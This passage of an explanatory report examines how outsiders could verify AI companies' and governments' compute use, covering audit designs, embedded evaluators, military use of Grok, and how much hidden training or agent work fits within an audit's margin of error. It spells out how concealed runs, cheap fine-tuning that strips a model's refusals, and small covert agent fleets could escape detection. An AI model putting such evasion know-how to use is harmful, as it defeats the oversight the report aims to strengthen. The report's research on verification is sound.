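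A company might also refuse to let an auditor handle its models and code. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design for governments that do not trust each other. Devices on the network cables record a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data and gives the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks records at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computing facility, which repeats the work and releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on in advance.

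The design is a working draft, and parts of it depend on guards and physical inspections. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping its cost below 10% of that of the AI hardware, and ideally below 1%. An audit that a company agreed to could be simpler, perhaps with the auditor working on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

Jobs that a company reported honestly will sometimes fail to match when re-run. Cankaya mentions faulty software and cosmic rays as causes, and small differences in how a server groups requests can also change a model's output. If one in a thousand honest re-runs failed to match, an auditor who re-ran 300 jobs every two weeks would see about eight false mismatches a year. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches, because a cheater could otherwise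 dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction.

### How accurate an audit could be

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would give companies a strong motive to get around it. They list seven ways the figures could be wrong. They single out two as possible without explicit deception: using compute outside the company's own count and misclassifying capabilities work. They recommend that companies explicitly deny doing either, which would make a false disclosure harder to excuse.

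They argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure". This figure is a forecast. No company appears to have undergone such an audit, so there is no observed error rate to compare it with.

The summary of their argument also doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the proposed limit. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. For the hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents, six percentage points is 60,000 chips, which is more than the 40,000 that the example gives to misuse checks or the 40,000 it gives to other research.

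Several ordinary errors could use up much of a six-point allowance. For example, if all the capabilities work ran on one type of chip and everything else on another, a 10% error in the ratio used to convert between them would change a true share of 66% into a reported 64%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could at least recalculate the split.

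Misclassification may matter more as a company slows its capabilities work. In the example, the share of compute outside capabilities work rises from 34%, much of which serves paying customers, to 80% after the move. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of this compute, the error would be about three percentage points before the move and eight after it. An audit that was accurate enough when the company had nothing to hide might therefore not be accurate enough once it had promised to cut back.

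### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has instead invited outsiders to work inside the company. In an essay on 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent access equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would be free to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

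Anthropic does not want to publish all of the data behind its compute figures. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that evaluators may see and the public may not. Five days later, Anthropic published its shares of research compute and planned for these evaluators to monitor such figures. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

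Lifland could accept part of this arrangement. He regards public disclosure as desirable but less necessary than having records that an outsider has verified.

The October update announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

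METR's first large assessment under the new approach, published on 5 November, covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. An outside organisation has therefore seen some of the figures that a compute audit would need.

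But METR was estimating the speed of research, which does not require reconciling the company's compute with its suppliers' bills. As of early December, no evaluator appears to have published a check of how Anthropic divides its compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include audits and embedded evaluators, but for now both depend on the company's consent.

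The evaluators also have less freedom to publish than the September promise suggested. Anthropic made the redactions described earlier under the terms of the November assessment, which let it redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

The new arrangement is still an improvement on the previous terms. METR's staff had agreed to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) before it was made. For that review, they saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

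OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms do not give them employee-level access. Apollo Research, for example, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The first assessments focus on safeguards and how models behave, so they are unlikely to produce a verified account of OpenAI's compute.

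### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which complicates its position. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It also states that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

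Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they examine pay them. Regulators address it by licensing auditors, limiting what else they may sell to the same client, and punishing bad audits. There are no comparable rules for compute auditors. A developer could still hire one firm to reconcile the chip-hours and another to judge what the work was for, so that the outcome didn't depend on one firm's approval.

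An evaluator also shows its independence in what it publishes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that access alone may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims by the developer, which would work well for a published compute split.

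### Disputed categories and private customers

Even an auditor with every log could disagree with the company about what a job was for. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. A better tool for finding a model's mistakes might help both safety researchers and those training a stronger model. Their rule would count the tool as capabilities work, which makes cheating harder but could penalise useful safety research.

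They reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use the other categories to improve its models substantially. That is a reasonable test for a limit on capabilities research. The boundary matters even less for an estimate of internal inference, because the auditor can add up all the inference the company ran for itself. The auditor would only have to settle narrower questions, such as whether staff testing a customer's product counts as internal.

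Customer privacy is a more practical obstacle. Some business customers buy a service with zero data retention, under which the developer promises not to keep their text. For their requests, the proposed log would record the account and the number of tokens but no transcript. An auditor could not re-run these requests or read them to see whether they looked like the developer's own research.

Cankaya's sealed facility would protect a customer's text from the auditor, but it works only if the operator keeps that text until the verifier has chosen its sample. The developer would have to change its promise to customers or exempt their requests. If it exempted them, the auditor could still check that the accounts belong to real businesses that paid for the tokens. The auditor could also refuse to count an employee's use as private customer traffic.

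### What a share leaves out

Cankaya objects to aggregate figures mainly because he expects that knowing the fraction of compute used for training or inference would not be enough to detect covert development or use. Governments might, in his examples, agree to require approval of each AI system before anyone uses it, even internally, or to ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. A company could break either rule without changing its published split. He therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of AI work.

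The log in Dean and Larsen's proposal lists individual jobs, so an auditor could look for particular models or uses. But the proposal sorts jobs by their effect on AI capabilities, and it labels internal inference "safety" compute if it has no significant effect on them. An AI-run lobbying campaign or spying on the company's critics would fit this definition. If a company has a million H100-equivalents, 4% of the total is 40,000 chips, enough to do a great deal of work that the public might object to.

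The random project descriptions would help only slightly. A project that used 0.1% of the compute in the sampled group would have about a 3% chance of appearing in a given sample of 30 descriptions. If the project continued for a year, with a new sample every two weeks, the chance would rise to about 54%, assuming the company described the project honestly.

Readers also need the total, as with Anthropic's July percentages. In the example, capabilities work falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. If the company's total then tripled in a year, as OpenAI's capacity roughly has, the 20% would equal 60% of the original total, and the company would be doing nearly as much capabilities work as before. Dean and Larsen's list of what to publish does not expressly include the total. An auditor who had confirmed the total with the providers could publish it alongside the split, though competitors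 would then learn it too.

For the narrower purpose of slowing research, shares may be quite informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labour and research compute together:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, cutting research compute from 66% to 20% of a fixed total would slow progress to about 58% of its previous rate if labour stayed the same. Progress could slow further in practice, because AI agents supply some of the labour and also need compute. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after allowing for the growth in research compute, and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict such compute. This conclusion depends on a simple model, but it gives a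 reason to care about how a company divides its compute, even if one cannot tell from the division what each job was for.

### Whether to verify inference before training

Some researchers would avoid most of these questions by starting with a simpler rule that lets chips run approved models but not train new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that governments could enforce such a rule fairly soon. A verifier could erase the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy a newly trained model before the operator could finish copying it. The verifier could also recompute enough of the outputs that the operator could smuggle out almost no data for reinforcement learning.

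The article estimates that such measures might take around a year to put in place, and guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that get around them. The guess assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up the research, which is doubtful given METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The equipment is also immature. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack reportedly took about a day.

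Lifland objects that research continues while training is on hold. AI agents can keep designing better training methods, and the company can apply them all at once when someone approves the next run. He calls this build-up a "software overhang" and wants to limit the research as well as the training runs. A verifier could also confirm that every chip was running only inference without learning how much of that inference was internal.

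Cankaya would instead start with the violation he considers hardest to detect, the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. He argues that a system able to catch this could also catch secret training. Starting there would make the first version more useful but probably much harder to build.

Another option is to let a company train new models but delay its own use of them. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a response to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, judges a limit on research compute about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Auditing a delay would require the same logs, because the auditor would have to find out which model each internal job used. Lifland points out that the auditor would also have to check that the company's researchers were not getting the same help through customer accounts or from a competitor's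 model.

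## Checking what governments say about their own AI use

A law can make a company open its logs to an auditor, but few outsiders can make a government do the same, and governments keep much of their AI use secret. A ministry might say that it has no large AI cluster, or that it uses AI only to translate documents. The evidence an outsider could find to check such claims depends partly on where the ministry's models run.

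### Three ways a government runs AI

A government can own the chips. It can also rent them in a classified region of a commercial cloud, which is a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon runs for secret work and keeps off the public internet. Or it can buy ordinary commercial services.

| | Own cluster | Classified cloud region | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | A sale to an agency or its contractor | A sale to the cloud company, among its other purchases | Nothing separate |
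| Energy | Demand at a government site, which may have its own generators | Demand at a company's site | A small part of the provider's total |
| Buildings | New construction, or an upgrade inside an old building | A data centre that may look like the company's others | Nothing separate |
| Spending | A budget line or contract, unless it is secret | A cloud contract that may also cover storage and ordinary computing | Payments for subscriptions or tokens |

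Government-owned clusters are probably the easiest to notice, and there may soon be more of them. The US Army is going ahead with data centres after a call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026).

Other projects put a company's cloud inside a secret building. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for handling intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Sales records might then list CoreWeave as the buyer of chips that only intelligence and defence agencies use.

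Spending records can also mislead. Amazon has offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). At $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would pay for about 57,000 H100s for a year, yet none of it might appear in the agencies' payments to Amazon. Those payments also wouldn't show how much of the credit went to storage and ordinary computing, which may well be most of it.

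### What published capacity reveals

In November 2025, Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. At the rate used earlier for large cloud companies, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 520,000 Blackwell chips, with the computing power of 1.3 million H100s. That total is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. In ninety days, the chips could complete about forty training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

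The price is also plausible, at most $38 billion per gigawatt compared with Epoch AI's rough figure of $30 billion. An outsider can therefore learn a fair amount about the project's size from one press release. But Amazon did not break down the capacity by region, site or agency, and the uses it mentioned range from drug discovery to analysing satellite images for the intelligence services.

In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced a more specific plan to use 100,000 chips for government work at Impact Level 6 and above, which covers secret data. If these are Blackwells, they would need about 250 megawatts. Amazon did not say whether they are part of the 1.3 gigawatts, so adding the two figures might count the same chips twice.

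Civilian laboratories tend to be more open. Nvidia has announced two clusters for the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell chips and Equinox with 10,000. It put their combined performance at 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second. That is 20 quadrillion per chip, about eight times what a Blackwell chip can do at 16-bit precision, presumably because Nvidia counted operations at a much lower precision. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the clusters would take nearly eleven days to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. An estimate based on Nvidia's figure, at the same utilisation, would be 1.3 days.

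Even after correcting for this, an outsider would not know how the laboratory divides its computing time. Nvidia described Solstice as serving security, science and energy, and the same 100,000 chips could be used for any of the three.

### Two billion tokens a day

Governments publish figures for AI use much less often than figures for capacity. One usage figure came out in June 2026 through a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over 27 gas turbines that power its data centres near Memphis, and the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. To support that request, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, submitted a statement about Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting system, which uses xAI's Grok model. According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), Stanley stated that Maven's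 users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, or up to six million pages of text.

Processing two billion tokens takes relatively little computing. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, needs about 1.5 × 10^20 operations to do it. An H100 could perform 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day at its 16-bit peak, so processing the tokens in a day would take about 17 H100s at 10% utilisation, or 170 at 1%. A model ten times as large would need between 170 and 1,700. Even 1,700 H100s would be only 0.13% of the computing power that Amazon plans to add for the government.

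The comparison is somewhat unfair because Amazon has yet to build much of that capacity, and Stanley's figure leaves out other networks, other agencies and any training. Agencies also need spare chips for busy days. But nobody could have guessed the two billion tokens from the 1.3 gigawatts alone, and Maven's use could grow a hundredfold and still fit within the planned capacity.

The public learned little about what Grok was used for, and all of it came from Stanley's testimony. He stated under oath that Maven had "enabled US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in Iran within 96 hours, according to Terra Daily's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He also listed intelligence, readiness and recruitment among Maven's uses, but did not explain how operators had used Grok in combat. He was trying to persuade a judge that Grok mattered to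 national security, so he had some reason to make its role sound large.

Nobody could have learned about the targeting work by watching the power plant. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, published thermal drone footage of the turbines, which is good evidence that the plant was operating. But the military's copy of Grok probably runs on separate machines connected to the top-secret network. If so, the targeting work added nothing to the electricity use in Memphis.

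Compute evidence can help show whether a government AI facility exists and how large it is. It can seldom show what workload the facility runs, because that takes meters inside the site or access to its logs, and it can almost never show the purpose. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" between locating a data centre and determining how it is used. Satellite images of a 300-megawatt AI site on an agency's land would be strong evidence against the agency's claim that it had no large AI site. But counting the agency's chips would hardly help to check a denial that it used AI to read its critics' messages, since perhaps 170 chips could process six million pages a day.

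### Who receives the records

Most schemes for tracking compute send the records to a government. In the United States, the Commerce Department would run the chip-tracking scheme and would have received the cloud providers' reports that Lu describes. The energy survey would go to the government's statistics agency.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a possible international scheme in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check that they have done so before supplying the chips. The notice would go to either the host government or a designated international body. The choice matters because a government planning its own secret training run would be notifying only itself if notices went to the host government.

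Records like these let a state check companies but don't let anyone check the state. They could widen the gap in what each knows about the other, since officials would see what every large developer was doing while developers learned nothing about the government's AI use. Suppliers may not know how a government uses their products. In Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon, the government no longer maintains that the company has backdoor access to its models once they run in a national-security system. There are good reasons not to give a supplier such access, but without it, an auditor probably couldn't find the military's use of Claude in Anthropic's logs.

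A government can also influence which records exist. Mississippi's regulators decided that xAI's turbines did not need a permit, so a document that analysts normally use to estimate a site's power may be missing. The Justice Department argued that enforcing federal law was the job of the executive branch, not private groups. If courts generally agreed, there would be fewer lawsuits like the one that revealed Stanley's figure.

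### Sources outside the government's control

Commercial satellites can photograph military bases as well as company campuses, although governments license the satellite operators and buy many of their images. If a base draws power from the local grid, the utility has meter readings, but it may not be allowed to share them.

Suppliers' accounts are most useful for checking very large purchases. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the 100,000 government chips are part of the 2 million Nvidia chips Amazon will install in 2027 and 2028, so the government's share is 5%. Amazon could double that share without buying more chips by diverting some meant for other customers. If it bought another 100,000 chips instead, the increase would be much smaller than the usual error in outside estimates of chip sales.

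An outsider would have few model developers to examine. The Justice Department told a court that Grok is one of just three models suitable for critical work across the Secret and Top-Secret networks, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. If any of the three developers published its revenue from classified work, outsiders could roughly estimate how much the military was using its model.

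Foreign intelligence services can look for evidence without the government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest that if an agreement included the United States and China, countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on those two to watch each other. However, these services often keep their findings secret, and a rival may exaggerate them. Foreign services are also unlikely to help citizens who mainly worry about what their own government does at home.

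Legislatures are better placed to ask what an agency uses its compute for, because they control budgets and can question officials. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees can do this in closed session. A committee whose technical staff had security clearances could compare an agency's chip-hours with its logs, much as an auditor would for a company, and publish only whether they matched. This would work only if the committee was willing to challenge the executive.

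Staff may know things that meters cannot record. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, where they can check the parts of their employer's declaration that cover their own work. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. But the employer would have to agree to send them, and a government with something to hide might refuse. Staff who disclose classified information outside approved channels can also go to prison.

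Whistleblowing is likely to work better as a check on training than on use, because training involves more people. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, but a small office could misuse a finished model. Baker and colleagues think that even if AI takes over much of the work, leaders, data-centre workers and people overseeing the AI systems might remain. A builder or technician could report that a secret site exists but would rarely know what its users were asking the models to do.

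Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another potential whistleblower.

### When monitoring concentrates power

A verifier with more access could learn more about workloads, and perhaps about purposes, but it could also abuse that access. Under one proposal, AI chips would slow down unless they regularly received a digital approval. This could stop forbidden training runs, but it would also let whoever issued the approvals shut down the AI systems of a rival company, a newspaper or an opposition party.

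Baker and colleagues propose several guardrails:

- **Confidential tests.** As with Cankaya's sealed facility, the verifier learns little more than whether the operator passed.
- **A limit on scope.** The rules leave out anyone using fewer than thousands of high-end chips.
- **Sensors that both sides can inspect.** All parties use the same simple, published design, take apart a random sample, and limit what data the devices can send.
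- **Shared control of enforcement.** Several parties must approve any action against an operator. Alternatively, the operator's own chips could issue the approvals while the verifier watched, with no power to block them.

They also decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, which might make interviews with staff more reliable but which governments could easily abuse.

These guardrails make the most sense between rival states, where each side has secrets to protect and the power to refuse. They are weaker within one country, where requiring several approvals does little good if all the approvers answer to the same president. The limit on scope protects small users, but by the estimate above it would probably also exempt Maven's two billion tokens a day. If governments lowered the limit far enough to cover Maven, they would also have to monitor many universities and medium-sized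 companies.

An international verifier would be less likely to serve one government's interests. Baker and colleagues expect operators to trust such a verifier more readily, but warn that it would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that sensitive computations could run in neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together.

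Governments could take the more modest step of declaring only where their large AI sites are and how many chips they hold. The UN board warns that even basic facts about location and capacity can reveal strategic secrets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and Amazon has already given a figure for its classified expansion in a press release.

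## How much hidden use fits within the margin of error

Even if an organisation declared all of its chips and let an auditor examine how it used them, some chip-hours would remain unexplained. Dean and Larsen forecast that a robust audit could keep the error to about 6%. For a large developer, that is enough compute to train a model or run many thousands of AI agents.

### Six per cent of 100,000 chips

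The following calculation is the author's own and describes an invented developer with 100,000 H100s. An audit covering ninety days leaves 6% of the chips' time unexplained.

- Available: 100,000 chips × 2,160 hours = 216 million chip-hours.
- Unaccounted for: 6% of these, or about 13 million chip-hours, equal to 6,000 chips running the whole time.
- If the developer used them for training, at 40% utilisation: about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
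- If it used them for inference, at 10% utilisation: about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations per token, so it could produce about 23 trillion tokens.

That is about 3 million tokens a second, enough for about 59,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second without pause. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to process prompts and the code, documents and results of their own actions that agents read. If each agent read ten tokens for every one it wrote, and the chips reached 40% utilisation while processing this input, the same chips could run about 17,000 agents.

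The table changes one assumption at a time and again ignores reading.

| Assumption changed | Training, in FLOP | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10^25 | 59,000 |
| 1% is unaccounted for | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9,900 |
| Utilisation is 20% for training and 1% for inference | 9.2 × 10^24 | 5,900 |
| The chips use 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 3.7 × 10^25 | 119,000 |
| The model has 37 billion active parameters | No change | 160,000 |
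| The model has a trillion active parameters | No change | 5,900 |
| The fleet has a million chips | 1.8 × 10^26 | 590,000 |

With the original assumptions, the developer could hide a training run nearly twice the size of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but not one that reached the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The unexplained chip-hours would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3 four times, or to do about 40% of Llama 3.1 405B's training. With a million chips, the hidden run could exceed California's threshold too.

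### Why the same percentage hides more each year

Many accounting errors grow with the size of the fleet. An auditor who misjudges utilisation or puts a tenth of the research jobs in the wrong category will miscount more chip-hours in a larger fleet.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, and Anthropic's from 209,000 to 1.19 million. With the same assumptions as above, 6% of OpenAI's chips could have done 7 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days at the end of 2024, and 3.2 × 10^26 at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, the figure rose from 4 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26. At both companies, a run above California's threshold could therefore fit within a 6% error at the end of 2025, but not a year earlier. This becomes possible at about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had passed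 that size by the end of 2025.

Larger runs could be hidden later. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. That would be 6% of a fleet of 3.3 million chips, a size OpenAI would have passed during 2026 if its capacity kept tripling every year.

An auditor would have to account for all but about 3% of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on a million chips, and all but about 0.3% to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. Cloud providers' invoices may be that accurate, but estimates of utilisation almost certainly aren't.

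Without an audit, the margin of error in OpenAI's chip count is much wider than the 6% difference between Epoch AI's two estimates for the end of 2025. Epoch based one estimate on OpenAI's power capacity and the other on its reported spending on cloud computing. The results were 1.74 million and 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, but 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. The 90% interval for the higher 2025 estimate extends to 2.19 million. If OpenAI had that many chips and its declared uses accounted for only 1.74 million, the remaining 450,000 could complete a training run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days.

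Some other signs of a hidden run depend on its absolute size. In a fleet of a million H100s, a secret run on 60,000 would still use 6% of the chips, but it would draw almost 100 megawatts. It would also need a large block of linked chips, and more people might know about it. As fleets grow, a verifier therefore has more reason to combine the accounts with power measurements and inspections. Hidden inference would be harder to find this way, because the developer could spread it across the fleet.

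Lifland argues that unmonitored compute can undermine almost any limit on the inputs to AI research. For example, a company that had promised to delay its own use of a new model could keep the promise on 94% of its chips and have the model do research on the other 6%.

### What better methods do to a hidden run

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.8 × 10^25 in about eighteen months. The hypothetical developer could then train it within the 6%, without buying more chips.

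The amount of hidden work that fits within a fixed percentage error grows as fleets grow and methods improve. If a developer's computing power triples in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, 6% of the new fleet can do as much as 54% of the original fleet could have done with the old methods. To keep the most capable hidden model from improving, an auditor would have to reduce the error from 6% to about 0.7% in that year.

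A newer model doesn't always need a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after its initial training. An audit that ruled out any run as large as GPT-4.5's might therefore have missed GPT-5.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data that may show faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and the text used here came from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026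 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

The compute needed for a given model is not necessarily falling seven times as fast, because a developer can lower the loss with a larger training run as well as with better methods or data. A chart of loss against date doesn't show how much each contributed. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better methods, a hidden run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could now produce a much better model than it could a year ago, but it would benefit far less if the gains came mainly from larger runs.

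In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator gw suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for part of the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for about two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time and more compute at roughly the same time. The resulting gain was delayed, and OpenAI could not repeat it every year. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but thinks METR should have included it.

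The measurements may also have flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used a small set of test text and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The data also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though OpenAI had greatly improved its models through later stages of training.

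Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. A developer could secretly improve an existing model this way, and neither the old threefold estimate nor METR's new figure would show how much compute the improvement took.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods give little benefit in small runs and more in large ones. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by four at 10^25 FLOP. A secret run on a few dozen chips might therefore miss much of the progress from new methods, but a run that filled the whole 6% would be large enough to benefit.

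Better data may improve training efficiency more than better model designs do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains amount to slightly less than a doubling each year. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so they may understate gains that appear only in larger runs. A hidden project inside an AI company could copy the company's best data using almost no chip-hours.

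Running the resulting model can still take a lot of compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on benchmarks has depended on more costly models. If a secret project needed the best possible answers, each agent might use far more compute than the example assumes, so fewer agents would fit within the 6%.

### Uses that need very little compute

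Many uses that outsiders might worry about are much smaller than the 6%. The table compares several of them with the invented developer's 216 million chip-hours. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is the reported hours, and the others assume the same utilisation and a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Hidden use | Chip-hours | Share of the fleet's ninety days |
|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 1.3% |
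| Running 1,000 agents for ninety days | 220,000 | 0.1% |
| Running 100 agents for ninety days | 22,000 | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 4,200 | 0.002% |
| Using another firm's model | None | None |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. At $2 per chip-hour, the example in the table would cost about $8,400. That much training could remove a model's refusals or make it favour a particular person's interests. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* notes that modest further development can substantially change what a highly capable model does. A California bill that failed in 2024 set a separate threshold for further development of such models, but compute records would do little to help enforce any threshold low enough to cover this example.

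A hundred agents would need about ten chips, or perhaps 35 if they also had to read a lot. The agents could spend three months searching a rival's computer systems for weaknesses or going through employees' messages to find a whistleblower. To notice them in the accounts, a verifier would have to explain all but 0.01% of the chip-hours, or about nine seconds per chip per day. No audit is likely to be that accurate. The verifier would be more likely to find the agents by reading a sample of the logs or talking to the staff.

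If an organisation uses another firm's model through that firm's ordinary service, the work doesn't run on the organisation's own chips. The other firm's records correctly show the compute as customer use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that a customer often doesn't know how much compute its requests take, but does know what it paid. The paper therefore recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute.

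A cost threshold would catch large purchases. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the output of 59,000 agents for ninety days would cost about $230 million, which would be hard to leave out of the accounts. The output of a hundred agents would cost about $390,000, which a large company or ministry could pay without attracting much notice. The model's supplier might recognise the purpose from the requests, unless it had promised not to keep or examine them.

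### False alarms

An honest developer's accounts will also have gaps. Dean and Larsen treat chips as idle if they are spares for failed ones, out of service, or in new racks that have not started work. As an illustration, they put the idle share at 7% of the fleet's chip-hours. If the developer estimated it at only 3.5%, the other 3.5% would seem to be missing.

A small error in estimating utilisation could add nearly as much. Suppose the developer declares a training run that took 80 million chip-hours, and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation when the chips achieved 37%. The verifier would calculate that the run took only 74 million chip-hours. The 6 million left unaccounted for are 2.8% of the fleet's total, and adding them to the idle time would put an honest company over the 6%.

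The verifier could learn what a normal gap looks like and raise an alarm only when a gap was unusually large. The smallest use it could reliably detect would then depend on how much the normal gap varies:

smallest detectable use ≈ 3.6 × the standard deviation of honest gaps

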